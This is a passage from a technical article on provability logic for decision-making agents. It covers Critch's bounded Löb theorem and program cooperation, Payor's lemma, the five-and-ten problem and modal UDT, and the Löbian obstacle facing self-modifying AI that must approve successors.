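| D2 | □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ) | □ₘ(φ → χ) → (□ₙφ → □ₗχ), where l = m + n + c |
| D3 | □φ → □□φ | □ₙφ → □ₗ□ₙφ, where l = e(n) |

D2 joins two proofs, so the length of the result is the sum of their lengths plus a constant c. The function e measures how much longer a proof becomes when one turns it into a proof that the original proof exists. Critch expects e(n) to be at most proportional to n in practical systems, because a program can check each line quickly if the proof records which earlier lines it uses. This bound is an estimate, and his argument for D2 is a sketch.

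The bounded proof also needs a rule for the parameter k. If PA proves a statement about all k in N characters, it proves the instance for a particular k in at most 2N + lg k characters plus a constant. The lg k term accounts for the length of k when written out.

### Critch's theorem and its proof

**Parametric bounded Löb's theorem.** Let p(k) be a formula with one free variable, and let t(k) be a computable function that grows faster than e(c lg k) for every constant c. If PA proves that □ₜp(k) → p(k) for all k, where t = t(k), then there is a number K such that PA proves that p(k) holds for all k > K.

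One function grows faster than another if it eventually exceeds every constant multiple of the other. If e(n) is proportional to n, t(k) must grow faster than lg k. The functions k, √k and (lg k)² all do, but 100 lg k does not.

The proof uses two further limits, r and s, that also depend on k. The limit r must grow faster than lg k, s faster than e(r), and t faster than s. If t is k and e(n) is proportional to n, then r can be √k and s can be k^¾, both rounded down. The line numbers below are those of the ordinary proof in the first section, and PA proves each bounded line for all sufficiently large k.

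| Line | Ordinary proof | Bounded proof | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | ψ(k) ↔ (□ᵣψ(k) → p(k)) | none |
| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | □ₗ(ψ(k) → (□ᵣψ(k) → p(k))) | l is a multiple of lg k |
| 6 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | □ᵣψ(k) → (□ₛ□ᵣψ(k) → □ₜp(k)) | r + s + a multiple of lg k must fit into t |
| 7 | □ψ → □□ψ | □ᵣψ(k) → □ₛ□ᵣψ(k) | e(r) must fit into s |
| 8 | □ψ → □φ | □ᵣψ(k) → □ₜp(k) | none |
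| 9 | □φ → φ | □ₜp(k) → p(k) | none (hypothesis) |
| 10 | □ψ → φ | □ᵣψ(k) → p(k) | none |
| 11 | ψ | ψ(k) | none |
| 12 | □ψ | □ᵣψ(k) | a multiple of lg k must fit into r |
| 13 | φ | p(k) | none |

Line 1 needs a diagonal lemma for formulas with a parameter, which Critch proves in the same way as the ordinary one. The limit r must be large enough for line 12 and small enough for lines 6 and 7. The growth condition on t guarantees that such an r exists.

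PA must also prove that these lengths fit for all large k, which Critch's statement of the theorem leaves implicit. Without this requirement the theorem is false. For a counterexample, let p(k) be the statement that no number up to k codes a proof of ⊥, and let t(k) be k if p(k) is true and 0 otherwise. Since PA is consistent, t(k) is always k, but PA can't prove this. PA proves □ₜp(k) → p(k), because if p(k) is false, then t(k) is 0, and no proof has 0 characters. But PA can't prove that p(k) holds for all k > K, because it would then prove Con(PA). The usual choice, t(k) = k, avoids this problem.

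### Bounded FairBots

Let p(k) be the sentence that FairBotₖ cooperates with a copy of itself. PA proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k, because FairBotₖ cooperates if its search finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. The theorem with t(k) = k then implies that the two programs cooperate whenever k is greater than some K. The theorem doesn't give a value for K. If k is too small for any relevant proof, both defect.

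Once PA has proved the general statement, the length of the proof for a particular k is a fixed number of characters plus about lg k. For k = 10¹², lg k is about 40, so the proof fits easily within the limit when k is large.

Critch writes that the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked all got this wrong at first. Most of them expected each program to wait for the other until both searches ran out. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that about 95% of roughly 100 computer science students and faculty also predicted defection, even after discussing the question in small groups.

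Programs with different code and different limits can also cooperate, but a program with a small limit may not even be able to write down its opponent's limit. Critch therefore considers agents that search further when the opponent's code is longer. An agent with limit k is G-fair if PA proves that it cooperates whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) characters that its opponent cooperates, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code. Any two G-fair agents cooperate if their limits are large enough and G grows fast enough that G(ℓ) > 6t(2^ℓ), where t satisfies the growth condition of the theorem but grows more slowly than k. If e(n) is proportional to n, t(k) = (lg k)² meets these requirements, so G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is enough.

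The running time is a bigger problem. A search through all strings takes time exponential in the length of the proof, which Oesterheld considers a reason to prefer programs that run each other. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs tried the proof of cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. But their programmers would then have to know the proof in advance, and the proof depends on how each program works. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two such programs with a heuristic search could run on an ordinary computer, and leave building them as an open problem.

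In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch adds that proofs avoid the endless regress of programs that simulate each other. Oesterheld's program avoids it as well.

### Other rules, other surprises

The same theorem determines the outcome for several other bounded agents, including CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. CupodBot cooperates with DefectBot when proofs are limited to 10 characters, because no proof is that short, but defects when the limit is 10⁹ characters.

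Critch and colleagues also introduce two agents that look for proofs of conditional statements. CIMCIC cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". For two CIMCICs, let p(k) be the sentence that both cooperate. A proof of p(k) with k/2 characters leaves enough room to derive the conditional that each program is looking for, so PA proves □ₜp(k) → p(k) with t = k/2 for all large k. The paper has the following results for large k:

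| Match | Outcome |
|---|---|
| FairBot v FairBot | both cooperate |
| CIMCIC v CIMCIC or FairBot | both cooperate |
| CupodBot v CupodBot | both defect |
| DIMCID v DIMCID or CupodBot | both defect |
| CupodBot v CIMCIC | left open |
| FairBot v DIMCID | left open |

Their version of the theorem requires only that t(k) exceed some positive multiple of lg k, which is too weak for the proof above. This doesn't affect the results in the table, because they all use k or k/2.

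FairBot cooperates with its own copy and CupodBot doesn't, even though CupodBot looks nicer because it never defects against a cooperator. Critch and colleagues apply this to institutions that can inspect each other, such as companies that read each other's bylaws. They advise an institution that is about to reveal its inner workings to switch from cooperating by default to cooperating only once it knows that the other side will. This is only an analogy, since institutions don't search for proofs in a fixed formal system.

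Randomized programs can also cooperate. Suppose each program cooperates with probability q if it proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. For large k, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. For q = 0.9, these values are 0.8 and 0.81.

### Payor's lemma

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, which Critch posted in 2023, proves cooperation with a lemma by James Payor.

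**Payor's lemma.** If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | tautology |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | D1 and D2 on line 1 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | the hypothesis of the lemma |
| 4 | □x → x | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | D1 on line 4 |
| 6 | x | lines 3 and 5 |

The proof uses neither D3 nor the sentence ψ from the proof of Löb's theorem, so it works in every modal logic that has D1 and D2, including logics without Löb's axiom. A commenter on Critch's post gives an equally short proof with Kripke models. If x is false at a world u, then by the hypothesis u points to a world v where □x is true and x is false. Since x is false at v, the same argument shows that v points to a world where x is false. This makes □x false at v, which is a contradiction.

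Critch applies Payor's lemma to three agents, whose theories may differ as long as each includes PA. Let E be the sentence that all three cooperate, and let □X now mean that X is provable in all three theories. Each agent cooperates if its theory proves □E → E. If all three theories prove this, all three agents cooperate, so PA proves □(□E → E) → E. By the lemma, PA proves E.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) explains the argument in terms of trust. A group is trustworthy if it cooperates whenever it can verify that it will (□E → E). The agents cooperate once they verify that the group is trustworthy.

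The agents' definitions are still self-referential, because E is about the agents and their rules mention E. Writing such agents requires the diagonal lemma or programs that can read their own source code. The lemma used in this proof only removes the need for a second self-referential sentence. Critch counts about 6 lines for this proof and 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem, but this proof is no shorter if Löb's theorem is already available.

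For proofs of unlimited length in PA, the new rule is equivalent to FairBot's. Let A be the sentence that an agent cooperates and B the sentence that its opponent does, and suppose the agent's rule is A ↔ □(□A → B). If □B, then □(□A → B), and so A. Conversely, if A, then □A by D3, because A is equivalent to a sentence that begins with a box. Applying D3 again gives □□A, which together with □(□A → B) gives □B. So A ↔ □B, which is FairBot's rule.

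*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (March 2026) favors the new rule because its proof of cooperation goes only two worlds deep, while the author's proof about FairBot goes four deep. A July 2026 follow-up is titled *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*.

### Limited searches and probabilities

Payor's lemma is more useful where D3 makes proofs much longer or is unavailable. With Critch's overheads, a bounded version works with much smaller limits on proof length than his bounded Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proves □ₛ(□ᵣp(k) → p(k)) → p(k) for all k. Line 2 becomes □ᵣp(k) → □ₛ(□ᵣp(k) → p(k)), which requires s to exceed r by a multiple of lg k. Line 5 requires only that s be at least some multiple of lg k. The function e doesn't appear, because the proof doesn't use D3. In the comments on his post, Critch conjectured a lemma of this kind but had not yet worked out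 the proof lengths.

However, an agent whose outer limit s is far larger than r can be exploited. Consider an agent that cooperates if it finds a proof of up to s characters that □ᵣA → B, playing against DefectBot. If the agent defected, there would be no proof of up to r characters that it cooperates. A long enough search could confirm this by checking every string of up to r characters, which would prove □ᵣA → B because □ᵣA is false. The agent would then cooperate, which contradicts the assumption that it defected, so it must cooperate with DefectBot.

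Payor proposed the opposite order of limits. For each length i up to k, his agent searches for a proof of i characters that if its own cooperation has a proof of i + C characters, then its opponent cooperates. He claims that two such agents cooperate if their limits are large enough, but gives no proof. He also assumes that proving an agent's own cooperation takes only C extra characters, whereas Critch's function e allows for an increase by a constant factor.

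Payor's lemma may also extend to agents that are uncertain about mathematical facts. Let □φ mean that φ has probability at least 0.9. D2 fails under this reading, because A and A → B can both have probability 0.9 while B has only 0.8. But the proof of Payor's lemma uses D2 only in line 2, where the implication is a theorem. When A → B is a theorem, B is at least as probable as A, so line 2 still holds, provided that PA can prove this. The same argument does not rescue the proof of Löb's theorem, which also applies D2 to implications that are not theorems.

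*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (November 2023) presents a probabilistic version of the lemma, but the author adds a caveat, standing by "some of the core intuitions". The wiki entry *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes a probabilistic generalisation as a possibility. Such a generalisation would need a useful theory of uncertainty that can prove the required facts about its own probabilities.

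Other recent work discusses how to interpret □x → x. *Comparing Payor & Löb* (November 2025) reads it as "belief in x is reliable". A commenter prefers "hope for x", because an agent should make the implication true only for an x that it wants.

### What Lean has checked about proof length

Saitou and Noguchi have checked some results about limited provability, but they measure a proof by the size of its code rather than its number of characters. In their coding, a text of k characters has a code of roughly 2ᵏ. Let T be a Σ₁-sound theory that includes IΣ₁ and has axioms an algorithm can recognise. For a computable function f and a number n, they construct a predicate that means "has a proof in T with a code smaller than f(n)". The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G that means "G has no proof in T with a code smaller than f(n)".

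Let G be the statement that G has no proof in T with a code below f(n). G is true, because otherwise T would prove a false statement that a finite check can refute. T can prove G by checking every code below f(n), but any proof of G has a code of at least f(n). In one example, f(n) is a tower of n twos with n at the top, so f(2) = 16 and f(3) = 2²⁵⁶. For n = 10⁹, no person could write down a proof of G, and no agent could find one.

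They also checked a speed-up theorem by Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski. If T doesn't prove σ, then adding σ as an axiom makes the shortest proofs of some of T's own theorems much shorter. For example, there is a sentence whose smallest proof code in T + σ is less than the logarithm of its smallest proof code in T. A bounded agent's choice of axioms can therefore matter even for sentences that both theories prove.

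These results show that some proofs must be long, while Critch's theorem needs guarantees that certain proofs are short. Saitou and Noguchi have checked a diagonal lemma with parameters, which line 1 of Critch's proof requires. If the bounded derivability conditions were assumed, the rest of the argument would be a fairly short abstract proof.

A concrete proof would need a proof system with efficient numerals and abbreviations, a predicate that counts characters, and explicit bounds for D1 to D3 and for inserting k. The existing Lean proofs of D2 and D3 don't provide these bounds, so one would have to construct the derivations inside arithmetic, or at least bound their lengths.

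## Can an agent prove its way into a bad choice?

An agent that acts on proofs about its own payoffs can take $5 when it could have had $10, without any error in its logic. This is the five-and-ten problem. Löb's theorem provides a proof that taking $10 would be bad, and that proof makes the agent take $5. Two FairBots cooperate through the same mechanism, since a proof that both cooperate makes them cooperate. A better proof search avoids the problem when the payoff depends only on the action, but no search is best in every case when the payoff also depends on what PA can prove about the agent.

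### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe the problem with two programs. The universe program U returns the payoff, which is 5 if the agent takes $5 and 10 if it takes $10. The agent program A has access to the source code of both programs. It searches for proofs of sentences of the form

(A = 5 → U = x) ∧ (A = 10 → U = y),

where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x > y, it takes $5, and otherwise it takes $10.

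Let φ be the sentence "if I take 5 I get 5, and if I take 10 I get 0", so that x = 5 and y = 0.

1. Suppose PA proves φ. The agent then finds a proof with x > y and takes $5.
2. U is therefore 5, which makes the first half of φ true.
3. A = 10 is false, and an implication with a false "if" part is true. So the second half of φ is true as well.
4. PA can verify these steps from the source code, so it proves □φ → φ.
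5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ, and the agent takes $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of φ spurious, although it is valid and φ is true. PA also proves the sentence with x = 5 and y = 10, but the agent ignores it because x is smaller than y.

A longer search doesn't help. If the agent searches only proofs of up to k characters, PA proves □ₖφ → φ for all k by the same steps. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem then gives a proof of φ that the agent finds whenever k is large enough.

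### Which assumptions depend on the search order

The argument assumes that PA can reason from the agent's source code, that "if I take 10" is an ordinary implication, and that the agent acts on φ if φ is provable. The last assumption holds for this agent by design, because any proof with x > y determines its choice. Demski and Garrabrant admit that this is slightly cheating.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, studied a less lopsided agent. It has an oracle that answers whether PA proves a given sentence. For each action a, the agent goes through the possible payoffs u in a fixed order and asks whether PA proves A = a → U = u. It records the first u for which the answer is yes, then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. If we let ties go to $10, Benson-Tilsen's theorem gives these results:

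| First payoff it asks about for $5 | First payoff it asks about for $10 | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 10 | 0 | takes $5 |
| 0 | 0 | takes $10 |
| any | 5 or 10 | takes $10 |

In the first row, suppose PA proves A ≠ 10. Then PA also proves A = 10 → U = 0, so the agent records 0 for $10. The agent records at least 5 for $5, so it takes $5. So PA proves □(A ≠ 10) → A ≠ 10, and by Löb's theorem it proves A ≠ 10.

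This argument fails if the agent first checks whether PA proves that taking $10 pays 10. PA does prove this, whatever else it proves, so the agent records 10 and never checks whether taking $10 pays 0. A proof of A = 10 → U = 0 would then have no effect on its choice.

In the second row the agent takes the right bill, but it rejects $5 because of a spurious proof that $5 pays nothing. A proof of A ≠ 5 would make the agent record 0 for $5 and take $10, so by Löb's theorem PA proves A ≠ 5. The arguments for the two rows cannot both apply to the same agent, since PA would then prove that the agent takes neither bill.

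Another natural order is to look for short proofs first. In this simple universe, the honest proof is short. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first raising the problem, shows how this search order can fail. Suppose U runs a long, complicated calculation before it returns 10. The honest proof becomes longer because it has to follow the calculation. A spurious proof can skip the calculation because it concerns a branch of the program that never runs.

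In an example from the same post, another program, Q, supplies the proof. Action 1 yields 5 and the alternative yields 10, but the agent takes action 1 if Q gives it a valid proof that action 1 is best. Q searches for such a proof, and if one exists, the agent takes action 1 and gets 5. The claim about the alternative is then vacuously true, so, again by Löb's theorem, the proof exists. Whoever selects the proofs can therefore lead an agent into a bad choice even if it checks that they are valid.

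### Doing what one has proved one will not do

Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule, known as "playing chicken with the universe", that blocks spurious proofs. Before considering any payoffs, the agent checks whether PA proves A ≠ a for any action a. If so, it immediately takes a.

If PA proves nothing false, it does not prove A ≠ a for any action a, because the agent would then carry out its threat to take a, making the sentence false. So the agent never has to carry out the threat. PA therefore proves at most one payoff for each action, since two different payoffs would imply A ≠ a. In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves A = 10 → U = 10, so it cannot also prove A = 10 → U = 0. Löb's theorem no longer applies to φ because, unless PA is inconsistent, a proof of φ would now make the agent take $10, which would make φ false.

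Benson-Tilsen showed that, for agents with a fixed order of questions, only one kind of order guarantees the best payoff in every universe. The agent must start with the highest possible payoff for every action. This has much the same effect as Nesov's rule. If PA proved A ≠ a, it would also prove that a leads to the highest possible payoff, so no action could look better than a. Starting with 5 for the $10 bill also works in the table above, but only because the other bill pays no more than 5.

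MIRI's *New report* (2014), which announced the paper, limits the conclusion to "this class of simple agents". But a more general argument uses only Löb's theorem. Suppose an agent would not take a even if it learned that PA proves A ≠ a. Then □(A ≠ a) → A ≠ a follows from its source code, so by Löb's theorem PA proves A ≠ a, and the agent never takes a, however much utility a would give.

Benson-Tilsen nevertheless finds the rule unsatisfactory. The agent seems to undermine its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether it would keep the rule if it could rewrite its code. The rule is also hard to adapt to agents that use probabilities. The obvious version tells the agent to take any action that has probability 0, but in one framework this may only force the action's probability to be infinitesimal.

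### Modal updateless decision theory

Wei Dai designed updateless decision theory (UDT) for situations where the environment depends on how the agent decides. A policy is a rule for what to do after each observation, and a UDT agent chooses the policy with the best expected outcome given that it follows that policy. In the problems here, the agent observes nothing, so a policy is just an action.

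In Newcomb's problem, the standard example, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. An open box contains $1,000. If the predictor works by running the agent's program, PA proves that taking only the closed box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. A proof-based UDT agent with Nesov's rule therefore takes only the closed box.

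*Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2017) formalizes such an agent in provability logic. The agent, modal UDT, goes through the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it tries the actions in a fixed order and takes the first one for which PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome". If PA proves no such sentence for any outcome, the agent takes a default action. As with a modal agent, actions and outcomes appear in its rule only inside boxes, so the fixed-point theorem determines what it does.

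In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the agent tries $5 before $10. It takes $5 exactly when PA proves A = 5 → U = 10. Since U is 10 only if the agent takes $10, this gives

A = 5 ↔ □(A ≠ 5).

So A = 5 is Jeroslow's sentence "I am refutable", which is equivalent to □⊥. PA is consistent, so the agent takes $10.

If the agent tries $10 first, PA proves that it takes $10, and therefore also proves the spurious implication A = 5 → U = 10. This does no harm because the agent already has the best outcome. Slepnev originally claimed that no spurious implications were provable. Fallenstein corrected this in the comments to say that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious implications.

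### When modal UDT is optimal

A problem is extensional if GL proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. For every extensional problem that can be written in provability logic, there is a number n such that modal UDT gets the best available outcome if it uses PA+n instead of PA.

To see why, suppose first that the agent's theory has an extra axiom that lists the true outcome of each action. The agent can then prove "if I take a, I get b" for an action a with the best available outcome b. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the action in the first such implication it proves. The outcome in that implication is at least as good as b, and the agent does get it, because the axioms are all true and so the implication is too.

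The extra axiom is unnecessary. Each entry in the list is a formula without sentence letters, so it is true at every world past some point in the chain of worlds used for modal agents, and PA+n proves it for large enough n.

*Troll Bridge* shows why PA alone may not be enough. An agent that stays off a bridge gets 0. If it crosses, it gets 10 if PA is consistent and −10 if not. Suppose modal UDT uses PA and tries crossing first. The chain of worlds gives:

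| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | crosses | stays | stays |
| Payoff | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The agent crosses at world 0, where all boxes are true. At world 1, "if I cross, I get 10" is no longer provable, but "if I stay, I get 10" still is, because the agent doesn't stay at world 0. From world 2 on, the best provable outcome is 0, for staying. PA therefore proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent gives up a payoff of 10. The agent crosses if it uses PA+1, or if it uses PA but checks staying before crossing, so the order of the actions can matter even when the agent checks the best outcome first.

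No single n is enough for all extensional problems. For any modal decision rule, we can construct a problem that pays less for the action the rule takes on that problem and more for any other action. The payoff depends only on the action, but an agent with this rule always gets the lower payoff, while some agent that always takes the same action gets the higher one. One defence of modal UDT is that it does at least as well as any rival on an extensional problem if its theory can prove what the rival does and what payoff it gets. On this view, a rival that does better wins because its designer knows more, not because its decision rule is better.

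### When the payoff depends on a prediction

The optimality result no longer holds if the payoff depends on what PA proves about the agent. Consider two problems with actions a and b. The first pays if PA proves that the agent takes a, and the second if PA proves that it takes b. An agent that always takes a wins the first, and one that always takes b wins the second, but no modal decision rule wins both. To win both, a rule would have to provably take a in the first problem and b in the second, so it would also have to do this at world 0. But all boxes are true at world 0, so the rule gives the same action in both problems there.

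In a more troubling variant of the five-and-ten problem, taking $5 still pays 5, and taking $10 pays 10 unless PA proves that the agent won't take $10, in which case it pays 0. An agent that always takes $10 gets 10, but modal UDT with PA takes $5. If it tries $10 first, it takes $10 only at world 0, where PA also proves that it won't. PA therefore proves that taking $10 pays 0. With PA+1 the agent takes $10, but the problem returns if the payoff depends on what PA+1 proves.

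*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* tests another repair. The agent's first search uses PA+1, its second PA+2, and so on, so that later searches can rely on the consistency of the theories used earlier. The post gives a counterexample showing that PA+100 can fail to predict such an agent even when it makes fewer than 100 searches. The axioms of PA+100 exclude every world below 100 but not world 100 itself. At world 100, PA therefore proves that PA+100 is inconsistent and so proves every statement about the agent, which changes what the agent does there. Even in some problems where PA+100 does predict the agent, an agent that always takes the same action does better.

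### Is the search at fault, or the conditional?

One view is that the agent's search causes the bad choice. PA proves the correct implication A = 10 → U = 10 in the original problem, and the agent goes wrong only because it acts on a different implication. Starting the search with the best outcome fixes this without changing what "if" means, and the optimality result extends the fix to all extensional problems, given strong enough axioms.

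A related proposal is to restrict what the prover knows. According to a comment on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, a prover without the agent's source code cannot derive □φ → φ, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. The commenter objects that this puts a barrier between the agent and the rest of the world. Benson-Tilsen considers a similar option, in which the agent evaluates other programs in its place instead of reasoning about itself. This method gives correct payoffs in simple universes. He doesn't adopt it, because he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction, and such agents must reason about what follows from their own actions.

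The other view is that A = 10 → U = 0 is not a reasonable way to express "if I took $10, I would get nothing". The implication is true of any action the agent doesn't take, whatever that action would have paid. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that agents need "counterlogicals", which describe what would happen if something logically impossible were true. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, also argue that a decision theory for agents embedded in their environment needs such conditionals, and discuss one attempt based on graphs and another based on proof search.

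The variant with a prediction is the best evidence for this view. In that variant, PA proves exactly one payoff for each bill, so the agent cannot have picked the wrong implication, yet it still takes $5. The implication about $10 is provable only because the agent takes $10 at a world where PA is inconsistent, so we learn little from it about what would happen if the agent actually took $10. Defenders of proof search can reply that the two problems in which the agent is paid for being predicted defeat every modal decision rule, including any that uses a better conditional expressible in provability logic.

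Agents that use probabilities instead of proofs have a similar problem. To evaluate an action, the agent calculates its expected payoff given that it takes the action. If it is certain it won't take the action, the calculation divides 0 by 0. Changing the order of a proof search doesn't fix this, so at least part of the problem lies in how an agent evaluates actions it knows it won't take.

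## Why does Löb's theorem stop an agent from trusting its successor?

An agent that acts only on proofs of safety generally cannot approve a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. If it cannot foresee what the successor will do, it must prove that any safety claim provable from those axioms is true. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only for claims it can already prove. This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle. An agent can avoid it by giving its successor weaker axioms, and some constructions avoid it without an obvious loss of strength, but they all have drawbacks. Recent work mostly uses probabilities instead of proofs.

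### The tiling problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They wanted to understand how an AI could rewrite itself many times and keep its goals, and they treated each rewrite as the construction of a new agent. Their announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, explains that the agents are called "tiling" because they approve the construction of very similar agents, which creates a repeating pattern.

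Let S be the sentence "no disaster ever happens", and let T be a theory that includes PA. An agent takes an action b only if T proves b → S. One available action is to build a successor that uses the same rule and theory. The successor may be much better at finding proofs, so the agent cannot predict its actions and has to reason about its rule instead.

1. The successor takes an action b only if T proves b → S. The agent can see this from the successor's source code.
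2. So if the successor takes b, then □(b → S), where □ means provability in T.
3. To conclude that no disaster follows, the agent needs b → S itself. It therefore needs □(b → S) → (b → S) for every action b that the successor might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only if T proves b → S.

This argument for approving the successor therefore works only if T already proves that each of the successor's possible actions is safe. A stronger theory doesn't help if the successor uses it too. If that theory proved, for every action, that the action is safe if provably safe in the theory, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove every action safe, including the disastrous ones.

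FairBot doesn't have this problem because its proofs make themselves true, whereas a proof that an action is safe doesn't make the action safe.

### A harmless successor that the agent cannot approve

The agent may have no other way to approve its successor. Suppose, for example, that the successor can wait, which is harmless, or press a button that causes a disaster. It presses the button if it finds a proof in T that pressing is safe, and otherwise waits.

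Let B be the sentence that the successor presses the button. T proves B → ¬S, so in T the safety claim B → S is equivalent to ¬B. The successor's rule then becomes

B ↔ □¬B.

This is Jeroslow's sentence "I am refutable", which is equivalent to □⊥. If T is consistent, the successor never presses the button. But T cannot prove this, because that would amount to proving Con(T). So an agent that uses T can't approve this harmless successor, but an agent that uses T plus the axiom Con(T) can.

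The example assumes an unlimited search. With a fixed limit on proof length, T could prove that the successor never presses the button, but that proof would be far longer than any the successor considers.

The obstacle thus applies to an agent if

- its theory T is consistent, includes PA and has axioms that an algorithm can recognise,
- it takes an action only if T proves the action safe,
- its successor relies on proofs in T or in a stronger theory,
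- it has no other proof that the successor's actions are safe.

Löb's theorem allows an agent to approve a successor that can choose only among actions already proved safe, or one that must hand over its proofs for checking. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore overstates the obstacle in describing it as "forbidding full certification of a structural successor".

Replacing proof with belief does not help if beliefs obey the same laws. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* points out that KD45, the usual logic of belief, has counterparts of D1 to D3 and an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. If the agent can form self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem applies to its beliefs. The axiom means "if I believe ⊥, then ⊥", so by Löb's theorem the agent believes ⊥, which contradicts the axiom.

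### A chain of three agents

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. For example, three successive agents could use PA+2, PA+1 and PA, where each theory proves the consistency of the next.

Consistency is enough here if the world is deterministic and a program could simulate it. If b → S were false, the disaster would happen at some step, and a finite calculation would find it. PA could carry out this calculation and refute b → S. So if PA is consistent and proves b → S, then b → S is true. PA+1 can carry out this argument because it has Con(PA) as an axiom.

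| Agent | Theory | Why it can approve the next agent |
|---|---|---|
| First | PA+2 | PA+2 proves that PA+1 is consistent |
| Second | PA+1 | PA+1 proves that PA is consistent |
| Third | PA | cannot approve a fourth agent that uses PA |

The first agent does not need to examine the third. Building the third agent is just one of the second agent's possible actions, and the second agent takes it only if PA+1 proves it safe.

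Each generation can then prove less than the one before, and the first agent's theory limits how many generations there can be. This is a problem because a self-improving agent should be able to build successors that reason at least as well as it does.

The sequence of weaker theories need not start with one stronger than PA. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) notes that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, proves the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms. An agent that uses ZFC could therefore approve a successor that uses a large finite part of ZFC, but that successor would need an even weaker theory for its own successor.

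### Descending without reaching the bottom

Benja Fallenstein found a sequence of theories that descends forever without falling below PA, and described it in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (2013). In one version, Tₙ is PA with the axiom

"if k is the smallest code of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, and k > n, then PA+(k − n) is consistent."

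If ZFC is consistent, there is no such k, so all these axioms are true. We show that Tₙ proves the consistency of Tₙ₊₁ by reasoning in Tₙ and considering two cases.

- Suppose ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. If Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, ZFC would prove that too, which would make ZFC inconsistent.
- Suppose ZFC is inconsistent, and k is the smallest code of a contradiction. Tₙ can check that k is greater than n + 1. Its axiom then states that PA+(k − n) is consistent. Given this k, the axiom of Tₙ₊₁ only states that PA+(k − n − 1) is consistent, and PA+(k − n) includes this. So Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

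The number k − n acts as a count of the generations remaining. Each generation lowers it by one, but it never reaches zero because k does not exist.

However, PA cannot prove for all n at once that Tₙ proves the consistency of Tₙ₊₁. Suppose it could, and let E be "some theory in the sequence is consistent". A consistent Tₙ would prove E, so PA + E would be consistent. This argument could be formalized in PA + E, which would then prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent. PA would then prove that every Tₙ is inconsistent, which is false. An agent in the sequence can approve its own successor, but PA does not prove that every later agent can do the same.

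### Parametric polymorphism

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also covers parametric polymorphism, which lets all the agents use the same theory. In a simple version, we add to PA a constant κ, which stands for an unspecified number, and for every formula φ the axiom

□φ(κ) → (κ > 0 → φ(κ − 1)),

where □ means provability in the new theory. So if the theory proves something about κ, it is true of κ − 1.

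These axioms are true whichever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they are vacuously true. If all the theorems are true when κ is n, then the axioms are true when κ is n + 1, and so are the theorems.

Each agent now acts only on a proof that no disaster happens in the next κ steps. Suppose an agent can build a successor with the same rule in one harmless step. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the successor acts only on a proof that its action is safe for κ steps, and the new axiom then implies that the action is safe for at least κ − 1 steps. Adding the first step gives κ safe steps, so the agent approves the successor.

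The axioms hold for every value of κ, so the agents are safe forever, but an agent can't derive this from its proof about κ. We also can't add the axiom κ > 0. If we did, taking φ(κ) to be ⊥ would let the theory prove □⊥ → ⊥, which states the theory's own consistency, so the theory would be inconsistent.

Parametric polymorphism works for avoiding disasters, but not for leaving a task to a successor. Suppose the goal is that someone presses a harmless button within κ steps. If κ is 0, the agent must press it now, so it cannot prove that its successor will press it in time. This restriction blocks what Yudkowsky calls the procrastination paradox. An agent that fully trusted its successor to have someone press the button eventually could leave the button alone, because the successor would only do what provably leads to someone pressing it. The successor and every later agent could reason the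 same way, and nobody would ever press the button. A theory that permits this reasoning proves something false, even if the theory is consistent.

### Weaver's alternative licences

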